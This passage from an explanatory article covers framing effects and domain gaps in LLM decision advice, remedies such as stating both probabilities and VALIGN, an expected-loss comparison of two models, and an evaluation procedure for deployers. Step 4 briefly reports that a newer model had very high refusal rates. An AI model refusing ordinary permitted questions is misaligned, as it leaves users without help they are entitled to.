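They tested two remedies on 32 of the scenarios, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. One was an instruction to base the recommendation on the underlying probabilities rather than their wording. The other was to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt.

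| Prompt | Recommendations changed | Flips between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversational wording, no remedy** | 34.2% | 0.5% |
| **With the instruction** | 22.8% | 1.6% |
| **With both probabilities stated** | 6.7% | 0.3% |

The 6.7% is about what ordinary inconsistency would produce, since two answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time. We should expect this because stating both probabilities makes the gain and loss versions identical. Always using the gain wording would presumably have worked as well.

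The remedy is still useful for a service whose users describe odds in different ways, because it gives them the same advice for the same odds. But this consistency doesn't show that the advice got better, either on average or in the worst domain. Most of the scenarios omit how good or bad the outcomes would be, so "uncertain" may often be the best answer under both wordings.

### Remedies that help one domain and harm another

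In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on the worst domain. They reworded two-option decisions about medical triage, US Supreme Court cases, moral dilemmas and conflicts between social roles, and counted how often a model's decision flipped. Some versions emphasized a particular value, some described one option more vividly, and others presented one option's effects as immediate and the other's as long-term.

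The time wording had its largest effect in triage. GPT-4o mini flipped on 62% of triage questions but on only 3% to 15% of those from each of the other sources. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, also flipped most often in triage. These flips may not always be errors, because triage is about who needs help soonest, and calling an effect immediate could reasonably change the decision.

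Simple remedies seemed to make the three small models worse. Telling the models to be objective raised the overall flip rate from 29% to 51% for Llama, from 22% to 52% for Mistral and from 32% to 53% for Qwen. Asking for reasoning before the decision also raised it, to 58% for Qwen. But answers chosen by coin toss would also flip half the time, so these prompts may have made the answers more erratic in general rather than more sensitive to framing. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shifted the models' answers to the original questions.

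One simple prompt asking the model to rely on its values reduced flips when the researchers put it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Flips fell by 8 points for Llama, 1 point for Mistral and 10 points for Qwen. The prompt helped less or did harm when they put it next to the question.

The researchers' own method, VALIGN, combines an instruction of this kind with changes to the model's activations, so it works only on models whose internals the user can access. It reduced flips in all three models, but its effect on accuracy depended on the domain. The table shows accuracy on the time-worded questions before and after VALIGN. The averages and gaps cover only these two domains.

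| | Medical triage | Role conflicts | Average | Domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 49.8% → 50.0% | 64.7% → 50.4% | 57.3% → 50.2% | 7.5 → 0.2 points |
| **Mistral 7B** | 45.8% → 52.5% | 62.8% → 62.4% | 54.3% → 57.5% | 8.5 → 5.0 points |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 50.0% → 54.2% | 54.9% → 71.4% | 52.5% → 62.8% | 2.5 → 8.6 points |

Triage was the worst domain for all three models. Its accuracy rose each time but stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and with only a few hundred questions, changes of a few points could be due to chance.

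Llama's gap almost disappeared because the model got much worse at role conflicts, while Qwen's gap grew even though its accuracy improved in both domains. Qwen clearly had the better result. A remedy should raise accuracy in the worst domain without lowering it too much elsewhere, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether it has done that.

### Choosing between two models

If no remedy works well enough, the deployer may have to choose between a model with a better average and one with a better worst case. Suppose two models have these accuracies across ten domains:

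| | Medicine | Each of the other nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.60 | 0.933 | 0.90 |
| **Model B** | 0.82 | 0.864 | 0.86 |

Model B is 22 points better in medicine and about 7 points worse in everything else. Which model to choose depends on how many questions are medical and how much a medical error costs. Let s be the medical share of all questions, and let a medical error cost k times as much as any other error. The expected loss per question is then:

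- Model A: 0.40ks + 0.067(1 − s)
- Model B: 0.18ks + 0.136(1 − s)

Model B has the lower loss when

s > 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.22k)

If all errors are equally serious, k is 1 and Model B is better once medical questions make up more than about 24% of use. If a medical error is five times as serious as any other error, the threshold falls to about 6%. The next table gives the expected loss per 1,000 questions, counting each non-medical error as 1.

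| Medical share | A, equal costs | B, equal costs | A, medical errors cost 5 | B, medical errors cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 83 | 138 | 163 | 174 |
| **10%** | 100 | 140 | 260 | 212 |
| **30%** | 167 | 149 | 647 | 365 |

The plain average is a good guide when people use the model about equally in all ten domains and errors are about equally serious in each. In the 10% row, it correctly ranks Model A higher if errors are equally serious, but Model B is the better choice if medical errors are more serious. If the deployer can estimate, even roughly, each domain's share of use and how serious its errors are, a weighted average is better than a plain one.

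The worst case matters more when the deployer can't estimate the share of questions from each domain or expects those shares to change. When errors are equally harmful in every domain, Model A could make 22 more errors per 100 questions than Model B if every question were medical, while Model B could make at most 7 more than Model A if none were. The worst case also matters when an error would do harm that good answers elsewhere can't make up for.

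Looking only at worst-case accuracy can also lead to a poor choice. A model that scored 0.83 in every domain would beat Model B's worst-domain accuracy by one point but do worse than Model B in the other nine domains. A more sensible rule is to set a minimum for every domain, such as 0.80, and choose the model with the best weighted average among those that meet it.

These thresholds also depend on how accurate the scores are. If Model A's true accuracy in medicine is 0.70 and its score of 0.60 was low by chance, the thresholds rise from 24% to 36% and from 6% to 10%. A service with 30% medical questions and equal costs should then choose Model A instead of Model B.

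A deployer may also be able to use both models, sending medical questions to B and the rest to A. If 10% of questions are medical, this would produce 78 errors per 1,000, compared with 100 for A alone and 140 for B alone. The reduction depends on recognizing which questions are medical, which is hard when someone asks about the cost of an operation or taking time off work for treatment. If the system sent a fifth of the medical questions to A by mistake, the total would rise only to about 82.

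### A procedure for deployers

1. **List the domains.** For each one, estimate its share of use and the cost of an error. Include rare domains where errors are expensive.
2. **Set the rule before seeing any scores.** Choose a minimum accuracy for each domain and the weights for the average.
3. **Write matched questions that resemble real use.** Include realistic stakes and say whom the decision affects. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when the gamble was worth $10, and 24% when it was worth $10 million. Kimi K3 was more cautious when choosing for a person than for itself.
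4. **Test the whole system.** Use the same system prompt, reasoning settings and tools as in deployment. Count refusals and hedged answers separately from wrong choices, since a newer model may refuse more often. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had very high refusal rates in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests.
5. **Confirm the weak domain on new questions.** A low score may be due to chance or to a few bad templates.
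6. **Try a remedy that fits the errors.** If the model misses the right calculation, name the method or add solved examples. If it makes arithmetic mistakes, have it extract the numbers and let a program compare the options. If its advice changes with the wording of the odds, state both probabilities.
7. **Measure every domain again.** Use questions that played no part in choosing the remedy, and check that the gain in the weak domain didn't come at too high a price elsewhere.
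8. **Restrict use where accuracy is still too low.** Send those questions to a better model or a qualified person, or tell users that the service doesn't cover them.
9. **Retest after every update.** A change to the model, the system prompt or the reasoning settings can create a new gap, and newer versions don't always improve steadily. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, the smallest GPT models became more risk-averse between the GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 generations, then returned to nearly neutral with GPT-5.6. Keep some questions private for these tests, so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.
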